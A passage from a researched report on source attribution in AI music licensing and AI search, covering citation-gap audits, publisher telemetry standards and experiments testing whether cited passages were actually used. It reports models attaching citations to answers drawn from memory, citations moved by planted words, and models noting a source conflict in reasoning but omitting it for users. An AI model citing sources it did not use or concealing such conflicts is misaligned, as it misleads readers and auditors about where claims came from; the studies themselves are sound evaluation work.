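STIM is more cautious in its answers to members' questions, where it calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and says that licensees will at first submit their analyses monthly so that it can evaluate the technology. STIM divides the payment for training equally among all the works in the licence. It uses attribution only for income from generated music, and where attribution is unreliable, it bases payment on how the service used the works in its training data. The licence covers only rights holders whom STIM has specifically consulted, according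 to STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included*.

Neither STIM nor Sureel appears to have published an error rate for Sureel's software. Potential users evidently still considered its accuracy an open question in July 2026, ten months after the launch, when two organisations of independent music publishers announced a trial of Sureel in a closed environment. The president of one of the organisations said in the announcement that the aim was to understand what the technology "can and can't do" (IMPF, 2026).

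Research on other methods gives some reason for doubt. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, asked when it makes sense to pay musicians according to an attribution score. They define a score's informativeness, $I$, as

$$I = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat a, a^*)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat a)},$$

where $a^*$ is what a musician's catalogue truly contributed to the model's output and $\hat a$ is the software's estimate. With ordinary random errors, $I$ is 0 if the estimate is pure noise and 1 if it tracks the truth perfectly. The recommended royalty rate is then

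$$\rho^* = \frac{I}{\alpha},$$

kept between 0 and 1, where $\alpha$ measures how much the musician dislikes unpredictable income. A fixed fee supplies the rest of the payment. For a musician with $\alpha = 2$, an informativeness of 0.8 gives a royalty of 40% of the revenue that the software attributes to the catalogue. An informativeness of 0.1 gives only 5%.

To measure informativeness, the researchers trained an audio model on 22 catalogues and compared the scores from two academic attribution methods with the effect of leaving each catalogue out of training. The scores pointed the wrong way for six catalogues under one method and three under the other. Fixed fees were the better contract for nearly every musician. Two methods could also rank musicians similarly but give scores that differed by orders of magnitude, which matters when the scores determine payment. Zhang and colleagues did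 not test Sureel, which may do better, but STIM's equal shares for training and its fallback for outputs are still sensible precautions.

Checking a commercial system the same way would be harder. *ARIA* (2026), a framework for diagnosing music attribution, describes retraining at the scale of audio generation models as computationally infeasible. It also found that methods based on musical similarity reflect what the comparison software was built to detect, not what influenced the model. A provider could therefore produce a plausible list of similar songs that had little to do with how the model generated its output. *TrueMuse* (2026) partly addresses this by training models on known sets of songs, so that testers already have the right answer.

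The licence has changed the steps before and after generation, but the music still comes from the model's weights. STIM says that relevant data is analysed and structured before the AI service receives it, and the service must then run its outputs through outside software and report the results. A developer could instead record which pieces of music it feeds into the model for each generation, which *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) calls input-based attribution and which resembles a retrieval trace. STIM's licence is the strictest known attribution contract, but its published terms accept an estimate of influence and do not require such a record or push the licensee toward retrieval.

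### Which came first?

A contract cannot have caused a design that was already in use when the parties signed it. The main dates are these:

- May 2020: researchers at Meta and elsewhere publish the paper that gave retrieval-augmented generation its name. The chatbot vendor Botnation dates it to 22 May.
- February 2023: Microsoft adds a chatbot to its Bing search engine that searches the web and cites pages.
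- July 2023: AP licenses its archive to OpenAI.
- December 2023: Axel Springer's deal promises attribution and links in ChatGPT.
- October 2024: OpenAI launches ChatGPT Search.
- April 2025: the Washington Post signs its display deal.
- September 2025: STIM launches its licence.
- June 2026: the UK's competition regulator orders Google to credit publishers.

Retrieval had been a named method for three years, and was already on sale in a major product, before the first of these licences. So the contracts cannot have led AI companies to invent or first adopt it.

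The licences may still have improved ChatGPT Search or brought its launch forward, and they certainly affected which articles it could show. OpenAI signed a deal with Axel Springer ten months before the launch, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Digiday that the company has "a direct feed" of its partners' content. But OpenAI could easily have bought the licences because it was planning a search product that needed news. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would need to know how often ChatGPT searched, and which sites it used, before and after each deal. OpenAI has not published that information.

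The other explanations for retrieval are stronger. A model cannot have learned from an article published after its training ended, so any company that wants to answer questions about today's news has to retrieve current information. The Axel Springer announcement gives "recent and authoritative content" as a purpose, and the Post's mentions fast-moving topics. Companies choose flattering reasons for press releases, but they would need retrieval to cover current news even if they had never said so.

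Fewer errors and user demand are also plausible explanations, but the evidence for them here is mostly what the parties say about themselves. In its announcement, the Post promised reliable information and talked of meeting audiences where they are, which a publisher would say in any case. A source page in the input gives the model something to copy from, but the model can still misread it.

Business chatbots provide a better test, because they often retrieve a company's own documents, which it can use without crediting anyone. Botnation gives prices, procedures and returns policies as examples, and calls retrieval the default for every serious business chatbot. Botnation sells chatbots, so that claim may be exaggerated. Still, firms clearly use retrieval where no attribution duty applies, to give current answers specific to their business.

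### What a contract can still change

When a system retrieves sources, a contract can affect how visibly it credits them. Marshall reported that OpenAI had offered partners priority placement and several kinds of link, including branded buttons below an answer and links beside quotations in the answer.

Such terms may bring readers to the source, though the figures are not encouraging. Price cites TollBit data showing that during 2025 the click-through rate from AI products fell from 8.8% to 1.3% for publishers with direct agreements, and from 0.8% to 0.27% for those without. Publishers with deals still had almost five times the rate of the others, so Radsch goes too far in writing that the advantage of having a deal "had essentially evaporated". But the publishers that get deals are mostly famous brands, which readers might click on anyway, so the gap doesn't show that the contracts increase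 clicks. At a rate of 1.3%, very few readers are checking an answer against its source.

Priority placement may make citations less informative. If a contract gives a partner's link a better position, that position partly reflects the deal. The system might also find the answer on one site and cite a partner that reported the same thing. No public evidence shows that this happens, but a contract that rewards prominent links without requiring them to identify the source the system used would allow it.

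Reporting clauses could do more for oversight. Kelly found that some publishers obtain usage reports, and that some require live dashboards in the largest deals. Others want logs of the prompts that triggered their content. If an answer about the best diet for heart health drew on Health.com, for example, the logs would show its publisher the question. The publisher could then compare the answer with its article and catch misquotations that clicks would not reveal. Publishers also want this data to follow a common standard.

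A log would be useful for this only if it included pages the system read but did not cite, and if the company kept it long enough for someone to check. Wolff and colleagues report that licences often contain rules on retaining and deleting data. Depending on their wording, these rules could require the company to keep the record or delete it. Prompt logs also contain users' questions, so a company has privacy reasons to limit who sees the logs.

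Most publishers have no such clause, and Radsch describes those that negotiate without usage data as "negotiating blind". Even a good report normally goes only to the publisher that negotiated for it and covers only that publisher's pages. An auditor would need the reports for every licensed page the system read, and a record of the pages it took from sites without contracts, to reconstruct a single answer.

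## What audits of AI search products have found

AI companies rarely show outsiders their full records, but researchers can collect answers from AI search products and compare the pages a system lists with the pages it cites. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for 13,929 answers from LMArena, a website where people put one question to two models and compare the results. About 3,600 users asked some 7,000 questions there in March and April 2025, and 11 models with web search answered them, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar.

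### The attribution gap

The paper's main measure is the attribution gap, the number of relevant pages a system read for an answer minus the number it cited. A system that reads ten relevant pages and cites four has a gap of six. The researchers took the pages read from each model's search log, and counted a citation only if it matched a page in that log. The results differed sharply by company:

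| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no page visited | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citation | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages visited | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Median attribution gap | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Every model had search switched on, but 15.6% of all answers involved no recorded search and 30% had no citation. Some questions may not have needed a search, since people also asked for things like creative writing. Still, for about a quarter of GPT-4o's answers and a third of Gemini's, the model either relied on its weights or ran an unlogged search.

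An answer with no search has a gap of zero, the same as an answer that cites every page the model read. Overall, 39% of answers had no gap, and the figures imply that two-fifths of those involved no recorded search. A regulator that judged compliance by the gap would therefore treat answers drawn only from the model's training as fully compliant. Strauss and colleagues recognize this problem and call answering without a search another way of exploiting publishers. That claim goes beyond their evidence, because no one can tell from an empty search log whose work an answer drew on.

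Among answers with a logged search, Gemini cited no sources in about 88%, Sonar in 9% and GPT-4o in 2%. Gemini's figure may be partly an artefact, because the researchers looked for citations in the text of each answer, whereas Google's developer API returns sources as separate data that an app has to turn into links.

To compare the companies on similar questions, the researchers fitted a statistical model that splits the expected gap into two parts:

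$$E[\text{gap}] = P(\text{gap} > 0) \times E[\text{gap} \mid \text{gap} > 0].$$

The expected number of uncited pages is the chance that an answer leaves any page uncited, multiplied by the average number it leaves uncited when it does. For a typical current-affairs question with five search results, Gemini had a 70.3% chance of leaving at least one page uncited, and its expected number was 3.04. Sonar had a 99.3% chance and an expected number of 3.12. The expected numbers are nearly equal because Gemini left pages uncited less often but omitted more when it did, about 4.3 pages compared with Sonar's 3.1. Sonar's usual number was higher than 3.12 because its median answer drew on ten pages rather than five, and each extra page read raised the expected number of uncited pages by about 13%.

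These gaps don't directly measure uncredited use. The researchers assumed that every page in a log was relevant, reasoning that the company had already removed irrelevant pages. A page therefore widened the gap even if the model opened it but used nothing from it.

### GPT-4o's near-perfect score

GPT-4o had an expected gap of only 0.18 pages. Strauss and colleagues think this is more likely because OpenAI's logs listed little beyond the pages the model cited than because its attribution was excellent. They found that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log. Either the model had fetched those pages but they were not logged, or it had reproduced their addresses from training. In limited testing, OpenAI's search also showed far more page visits in its user interface than in the logs it sent to developers.

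Later evidence favours the filtering explanation. AirOps's research on ChatGPT indicates that OpenAI's search reads more pages than it cites, as does OpenAI's list of consulted pages. These findings concern later products, so they don't settle what GPT-4o did in the spring of 2025, but they make it unlikely that OpenAI's search was citing nearly everything it read.

A company can shrink its attribution gap by citing more pages or by logging fewer, which is a serious weakness in the measure. If a regulator or newspaper ranked products by this gap, a company that disclosed every page would look worse than one that hid most of them.

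### Does design explain the differences?

Strauss and colleagues argue that poor attribution is a design choice rather than a technical limit. Their main evidence is a measure they call citation efficiency, the number of extra citations a model gives for each additional page it visits. It ranged from 0.19 for one version of Sonar to 0.45 for another. At those rates, visiting ten more pages would add about two citations for the first and four or five for the second. Efficiency varied much more among each company's own models than between companies.

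The measure has a flaw, though. For each question, the researchers compared two models and estimated how the difference in their citations changed with the difference in pages visited, so a model's result also depends on its opponent. Suppose a model always visits four pages and never cites any. On one question, its opponent visits ten pages and cites five, so the differences are −6 pages and −5 citations. On the next, the opponent visits six and cites three, so the differences are −2 and −3. The gap has narrowed by four pages and two citations, which gives the model that never cites an efficiency of 0.5.

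Something like this probably happened with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which ranked third of the 11 models with an efficiency of 0.43, even though Gemini models hardly ever cited anything. So the range of 0.19 to 0.45 is weak evidence about what better engineering could achieve. The raw counts support the paper's conclusion better. Sonar cited at least one page in 89% of its answers, so citing pages was feasible in early 2025.

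Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and an app built on a developer interface can behave differently from the company's own product, so the exact percentages are not a reliable guide to current products. Any repeat of the study on current models would still depend on the company's own log.

### Do citations lead to the right source?

A small attribution gap is little use if the links are wrong, and Strauss and colleagues did not test whether a cited page supported the answer. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, describes a simple test of source-finding that Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism had run in early 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article that an ordinary Google search could trace to the original within its first three results.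 They gave the excerpts to eight AI search tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries.

Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3. They seldom declined to answer when they couldn't find the article, and the paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented links. Others cited a syndicated or copied version of the article, which deprives the publisher of credit but may be enough for a reader who only wants to check the words.

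Few people use AI search to identify a quotation, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger study published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, came closer to normal use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all answers, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

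Gemini again did worst, with "significant" sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against less than 25% for each of the others. The EBU study tested the consumer products, so the way Google's developer interface returns sources can't explain this result. The result makes Gemini's poor score from Strauss and colleagues more believable, even if 92% was too high. Broadcasters have a stake in how AI companies treat their work, and deciding which problems are "significant" takes some judgment, but it is hard to see why either would count against Gemini so much more than its rivals.

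The Tow Center concluded that licensing deals gave publishers "no guarantee" of accurate citations. For example, ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, although the paper's owner, Hearst, had a deal with OpenAI. This shows that citations can be inaccurate despite a licence, but it doesn't show that licences make no difference. Each deal covered one publisher and one AI company, so only a few of the 160 pairings of tool and publisher involved a licence, and each pairing had just ten excerpts. A fair test would need many more articles from publishers of similar size and fame, with and without deals.

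### What a complete retrieval trace would contain

Strauss and colleagues want AI companies to give developers a retrieval trace for every answer, in a standard format. Each page would carry a fixed identifier and the relevance score the system gave it, from the search through to the citation. For the question about Claude Shannon's birth date, such a trace might show that the system retrieved eight pages, scored a university biography highest and cited only Wikipedia, which came third. An auditor could then ask why the system didn't cite its top result.

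The identifier would usually be a hash, a short code that software computes from a piece of data. Anyone with the same data can recompute the code and check whether it matches, but nobody can turn the code back into the original text, so the trace could identify a copyrighted article without reproducing it. The paper allows a hash of either the page's address or the file itself. A hash of the address identifies the page but not what it contained that day, whereas an auditor with an archived copy can use a hash of the file to confirm that the system fetched that exact version.

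An auditor would also need the time of each fetch and the passages given to the model, because a system may retrieve a long article and pass on only two paragraphs. Monitoring software for developers can already record most of this, and the researchers argue that adopting a common format would take only small changes. They are probably right about the engineering, but they go too far in suggesting that anyone could then verify what a model had received, because the AI company would still write the trace.

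### The publishers' standard

News publishers have since written their own reporting standard through a coalition called Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR). It formed in March 2026 with members including the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian. By mid-October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

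SPUR released version 1.0 of its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, lists the five kinds of event that an AI company would report:

- retrieved: the system obtains a publisher's content;
- grounded: the content enters the material the model uses to write its answer;
- cited: the answer refers to the content;
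- presented: the user sees some of it;
- engaged: the user does something with it, such as clicking a link.

According to the media journalist Ulrike Langer, who described the draft in July, the report of a retrieval would cover content taken from a stored copy as well as from a fresh visit to the site. This would capture uses that publishers' server logs miss, since a system can fetch an article once and use its copy a thousand times while the server records only one visit.

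The grounding report matters most for attribution. If a newspaper's articles entered the model's input 1,000 times in a month and received 200 citations, the paper would know that 800 uses went uncredited. That is essentially the attribution gap, calculated for one publisher. (Whether the model made any use of an article in its input is a separate matter, which neither proposal records.)

The two proposals differ most in who would see the data. Strauss and colleagues would put the whole trace in the response sent to developers, who could pass it to an auditor. Under an early version of the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, the reports go through an intermediary that shows each publisher only its own events, so no single publisher could reconstruct an answer, as with the usage reports in licensing contracts. The intermediary would be better placed to do so, but it would miss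 any page whose owner had not joined the scheme.

The preview also explains that a publisher could make reporting compulsory through a licence. The standard itself can't impose a minimum level of reporting on an AI system, but a licence can refer to the standard and require, for instance, reports up to the grounding stage. This protects a publisher with enough bargaining power to get a licence, but it doesn't bind a company that takes an article without one.

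### Who has adopted it

No AI company had committed to the standard when SPUR released it. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* reported in July that TollBit and two other licensing startups planned to build it into their products, and that Microsoft had attended a feedback session. These startups can report what passes through their own services, but AI companies have to provide the grounding and citation reports because a model's input and answers are inside their systems.

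SPUR has invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board, but none had confirmed by early October. According to Abu-Fadel, SPUR's technical lead, Alex Springer, told Digiday that OpenAI was aware of the standard but had not commented on it. Springer also noted that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to offer their own usage reports. Those reports may reduce the pressure on the companies to adopt anyone else's format, and they let each company decide what to leave out.

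David Buttle, one of SPUR's founders, expects AI companies to join because those that refuse will lose access to the most valuable journalism. He may be right about some breaking news and specialist reporting. His argument is less convincing for facts that many sites publish, because an AI system can retrieve them from a site that doesn't require reports, or answer from its weights, which leaves no retrieval to report.

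Sweeting (2026), in *Controlling the Machines*, compares SPUR's plan with the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled the licence for the format's copy protection, so manufacturers had to accept the studios' technical rules if they wanted their players to show Hollywood films. Publishers have no such power over AI companies, which built their products first. Sweeting suggests that fear of lawsuits or a government mandate might give AI companies the incentive they lack. Seven publisher groups have already asked leaders to commit to monitoring how AI systems use news, ahead of a summit between the EU and Canada at the end of October, as Rijo reported in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries* (2026).

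Some publishers need the data less than others. Le Monde has deals with guaranteed minimum payments from OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and Langer quotes its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asking why the company should join a coalition and "pay fees". A flat payment favours retrieval, but it gives the publisher less reason to insist on the record of each use that an auditor would want.

### What outsiders can check

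SPUR's draft acknowledged that four of its five events had no independent observer and that only retrieval could be checked against a publisher's own records. A company could be required to sign its reports cryptographically, but a signature would prove only who sent a report, not that the report was true or that the company had reported everything.

That is right for the monthly totals a publisher would receive, but outsiders can check rather more in individual cases:

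| Event | What an outsider can observe | What only the AI company can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Visits to the publisher's own site | Uses of a stored copy |
| Grounded | Nothing directly | Which passages entered the model's input |
| Cited | Links in answers to the outsider's own questions | Links in everyone else's answers |
| Presented | What appears in those same answers | What other users saw |
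| Engaged | Clicks that reach the publisher's site | Actions inside the AI product, such as copying text |

An auditor can use the observable parts of a system to catch an incomplete log. Strauss and colleagues did this when they found GPT-4o citing pages that its log didn't list. An auditor could also publish an invented fact on a new web page, wait for the system to repeat it, and check whether the log lists the page. If the page's server recorded a visit and the answer contained the fact, but the log omitted the page, the log would be incomplete. An auditor could repeat this with hundreds of pages to estimate how often the log omits pages the system used.

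Such tests can prove that a log is incomplete, but a company could pass them and still leave out other pages, such as those from publishers that are suing it. Checking for that requires access to the company's own systems. Buttle wants publishers to negotiate audit rights into their licences and expects specialist firms to do the checking, as happened in online advertising after years of fraud. But advertisers were paying customers who could take their money elsewhere. In AI licensing, the company that keeps the log is also the one that pays, so under a usage-based deal it saves money whenever it fails to report a use.

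## Experiments on whether a cited source was used

Even a complete and accurate retrieval trace would show only which pages entered a model's input, not whether the model used them. Checking the cited page doesn't settle this either, because Claude Shannon's birth date would match the cited Wikipedia article whether the model copied the date from the article or recalled it and then added the citation.

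To tell whether an AI system used a source or only cited it, a researcher has to change what the system retrieves and ask the question again. They can add words to a retrieved page, change a fact in it or delete the page, then see whether the answer or the citation changes. The choice of change matters because a citation can pass one test and fail another.

### Planting an answer's own words in another page

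Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers grounded in documents. After the model had answered a question with citations, the researchers took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", appended it to a page that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. A phrase without context is not evidence, so a model that cites pages for the evidence they contain should ignore it.

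The model repeated the phrase in 63 to 70% of the reruns. In those, it cited the doctored page 12% of the time if the page came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised. That overstates the result, because the 57% measures how often the model cited a page with the answer added to the end, and ordinary pages aren't altered this way. The test also lacked a baseline, so some of those citations might have appeared without the planted words.

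Khan and Bhuyan added the baseline in September 2026. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, which had to answer from five passages and end each sentence with exactly one citation. In one example, they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the first passage, from an article about him. The fourth passage was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that never mentions Ledger. The researchers appended four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the fourth passage and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the input.

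To find out how much of this the planted words cause, Khan and Bhuyan run the same pages without those words and subtract:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control}).$$

In the researchers' main test, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the four planted words restores the original input exactly, and the model always chooses its most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that page. The control matters much more when they plant words in a page that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model then cited the page somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90% of the time, but it did so 100% of the time with nothing planted, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citation.

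On four sets of questions, the main test gave these rates for the Qwen model:

| Question set | Passages from | Claims tested | Citation moved to the planted page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Other web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

The paper's summary figure of one citation in seven fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the rate on the third, QAMPARI, was one in eleven. RAGTruth has both longer answers and different source texts, so the experiment can't show which explains its low rate.

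Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may just have been following instructions. The prompt told it to answer only from the passages, and after the planting, the cartoon passage did contain the words "Heath Ledger plays the", right after a sentence about the Joker. They have not checked a sample by hand to see how often this explanation applies. The objection has some merit, but it doesn't explain why the model switched away from an article that states the fact properly.

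The test also does not establish that the model answered from memory, as the word "post-rationalisation" suggests. The model could have got the answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen a citation by matching words. The citation would still be a poor guide to the answer's source, even though the answer did not come from the model's weights.

### Rewarding correct answers did not help

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The agents' developers had each trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer matched a reference answer. A model that has learned to find correct answers might also have learned to cite the sources where it found them.

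Search-R1 and ReSearch moved their citations to the planted page about as often as the original model. R-Search moved them more often on all four question sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 5.9% against 2.9%. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a big improvement but not a small one.

The likely explanation is that the reward did not depend on citations, so an agent was not penalized for citing the wrong page. One caveat is that these agents normally run their own searches, but here they had to work from five passages someone else had chosen.

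### Changing a fact in the pages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether an answer came from memory. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers find a number, typically a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, and replace it throughout the passages with a false one.
3. They ask the question again.
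4. If the model gives the false number, they count the claim as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, they count it as coming from memory. They discard most cases with neither number or both.

For example, they changed the year in the passages about the first iPhone to 1967, and a Qwen model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. When they changed the year in passages about the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952, the same model still answered 1977 and cited three of those passages for it.

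| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family the rate rises with size, probably because larger models remember more facts. The evidence for this rise comes mostly from the smallest and largest models, since those with 3 and 7 billion parameters have about the same rate. Size also doesn't fully explain the rate, because Llama's is nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

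These rates depend heavily on how far the researchers moved the date. The table uses their default of 18 to 40 years. With a change of only two to five years, the 7-billion-parameter model answered from memory 4.6% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 8.5%. With a change of 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject a date that is off by two centuries, and Abbas and colleagues concede that they are partly measuring resistance to implausible evidence. The results for small changes therefore better indicate how these two models treat ordinary pages.

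Earlier research had the same difficulty. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two experiments. In one, researchers swapped names in a passage, and models still answered from memory 47% of the time. In the other, models followed fluently written false passages 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the false evidence. Any such percentage therefore depends on how the passage was edited as well as on the model.

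Abbas and colleagues also found a mistake in their own method. At first they changed the number in the body of each passage but not in its title, so the body of a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might date the games to 2029. A model that took 2016 from the title would have used the passage, but the researchers would have counted its answer as coming from memory. They found the problem when human reviewers disagreed with the automatic labels. After they corrected it and discarded cases in which the question itself revealed the number, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

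The four models with at least 3 billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100% of their claims from memory, within a few percentage points of the rate for claims from the passages. A citation therefore gives a reader almost no information about where a claim came from.

### Entailment checking

Rerunning a question with edited pages is too laborious for everyday use, so Abbas and colleagues tried easier ways to identify claims a model had made from memory. The usual automatic method, entailment checking, uses a second model to assess whether a passage implies a claim. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

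Entailment checking averaged 0.51. Three other entailment models did little better, and checking only the cited passage didn't help.

Abbas and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model answering from memory selects a page that matches its memory. This can't explain their result, because they had removed the original number from every passage, but it is a sound argument about ordinary retrieval, where the page and the memory usually match. None of the 7-billion-parameter model's 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the number stated, compared with 96.5% of its cited claims from the passages. A program that searched the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly.

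The chance-level score therefore shows mainly that these entailment models are bad at detecting wrong numbers. The stronger reason not to treat support as evidence of use is that a source can support a statement without having been used to produce it, which would be true even if the checker were perfect.

### Context attribution by deleting passages

Context attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. The simplest version is leave-one-out, which deletes one passage at a time and measures how much less probable the original answer becomes.

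Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a more economical method that deletes random combinations of sentences. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays in the input and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that the model writes its original answer from what remains. The method fits a simple formula to the results of many such deletions:

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i.$$

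The weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$, and the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences that mattered most in a 98-sentence document.

Deleting sentences from a source and measuring how much the answer changes can reveal things a support check would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the sentence doesn't support the claim, but deleting it still changes the answer. If the model answered from memory, no deletion should change the answer much.

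In the test by Abbas and colleagues, though, leave-one-out scored only 0.54 to 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they tried it on, no better than guessing. One reason is that sources often repeat each other. If five retrieved pages give Shannon's birth date, deleting one makes little difference, and the model can still give the date from memory when all five are deleted, as Trinh and colleagues had found. Deletion also removes support for one date without offering another, whereas changing the date makes the model choose between two.

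In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) found a related problem with questions that require facts from two documents. Removing both supporting passages hurt performance far more than removing either one, so testing passages one at a time can miss much of their joint effect. Retrieved text also often mattered, since removing a relevant passage, or replacing it with an unhelpful one on the same topic, substantially reduced the accuracy of both Qwen-3 8B and the much larger GPT-5.2.

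The best detectors that Abbas and colleagues tried looked only at the disputed number and compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages. They averaged 0.79, which is still not good enough for practical use. If missing a memory claim costs $c$ times as much as flagging a sound one, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of correct flags exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With equal costs, at least half the flags must be right, and the best share on any model was 45%.

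These detectors detect what the model has memorized rather than what it used. Without any passages, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce the right number for 220 of 425 claims, but it still followed the edited passages for 191 of those 220.

### How one model decides to cite

Unfaithful citations are easier to understand if citing and answering are separate processes inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for evidence of this separation inside Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a one-sentence document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and asked it to name the capital of Uganda and cite the document only if it was relevant. They then repeated the question with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. After naming the capital, the model could either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence, and they measured how strongly it preferred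 the bracket.

They used activation patching, which means copying part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. The score for each part is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{irrelevant}}{\text{relevant} - \text{irrelevant}},$$

where each term is the strength of that preference in one run. A score of 1 means that copying this part alone restores the full preference for citing, and 0 means that it does nothing.

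One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal state at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both. That state appears to encode that the document mentions the same country. The state at the answer was not among the most decisive, although we would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% also restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers.

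van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can choose its citation by a shallow matching process that runs in parallel with answering. This would explain why four planted words were enough to move the Heath Ledger citation. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so the separation is partly an inference. Their test also made matching unusually effective. The relevant and irrelevant documents had the same form, so the name of the country was all the model needed to tell them apart. A model that has to choose among ten long articles about Uganda might do something more sophisticated.

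### Would larger models do the same?

Most of these experiments used open models far smaller than those behind current products. Command R+ is the main exception, and it dates from 2024. Abbas and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, so it would be risky to assume that their upward trend continues in much larger models.

Their test also works only when the same number appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of answers to their main set of short factual questions met this condition, but only 16.5% of longer explanations did. For the longer explanations, the 7-billion-parameter model's memory rate was 4.5%, based on just four claims. So we can learn very little from these experiments about citations for arguments, summaries or advice.

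Better models may also detect the edits. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated the date but added that it "could be an error in the provided information". About a quarter of its answers included objections like this, while the other models' answers almost never did. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, and excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20%. Models may also use passages that appear to contain errors differently from ordinary pages, which would make the test less informative as models improve.

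*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) found that, on every question set but one, more capable models mostly adopted the answer in a document that contradicted their memory, usually without registering the conflict. GPT and Claude kept to their own answers most often. Gemini and two open models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user, so a reader who sees only the final answer would not know that the model had identified the conflict.

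*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered scientific questions mainly from memory when the retrieved text was noisy. This evidence is weaker because it comes from an automatic score on 47 questions, not from testing whether changing the passages changed the answers. Both models scored higher overall than the paper's own system, which stayed closer to its sources. Answering from memory can therefore be a sensible response to poor search results, but a citation attached to such an answer misleads the reader about where it came from.

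### Most citations passed

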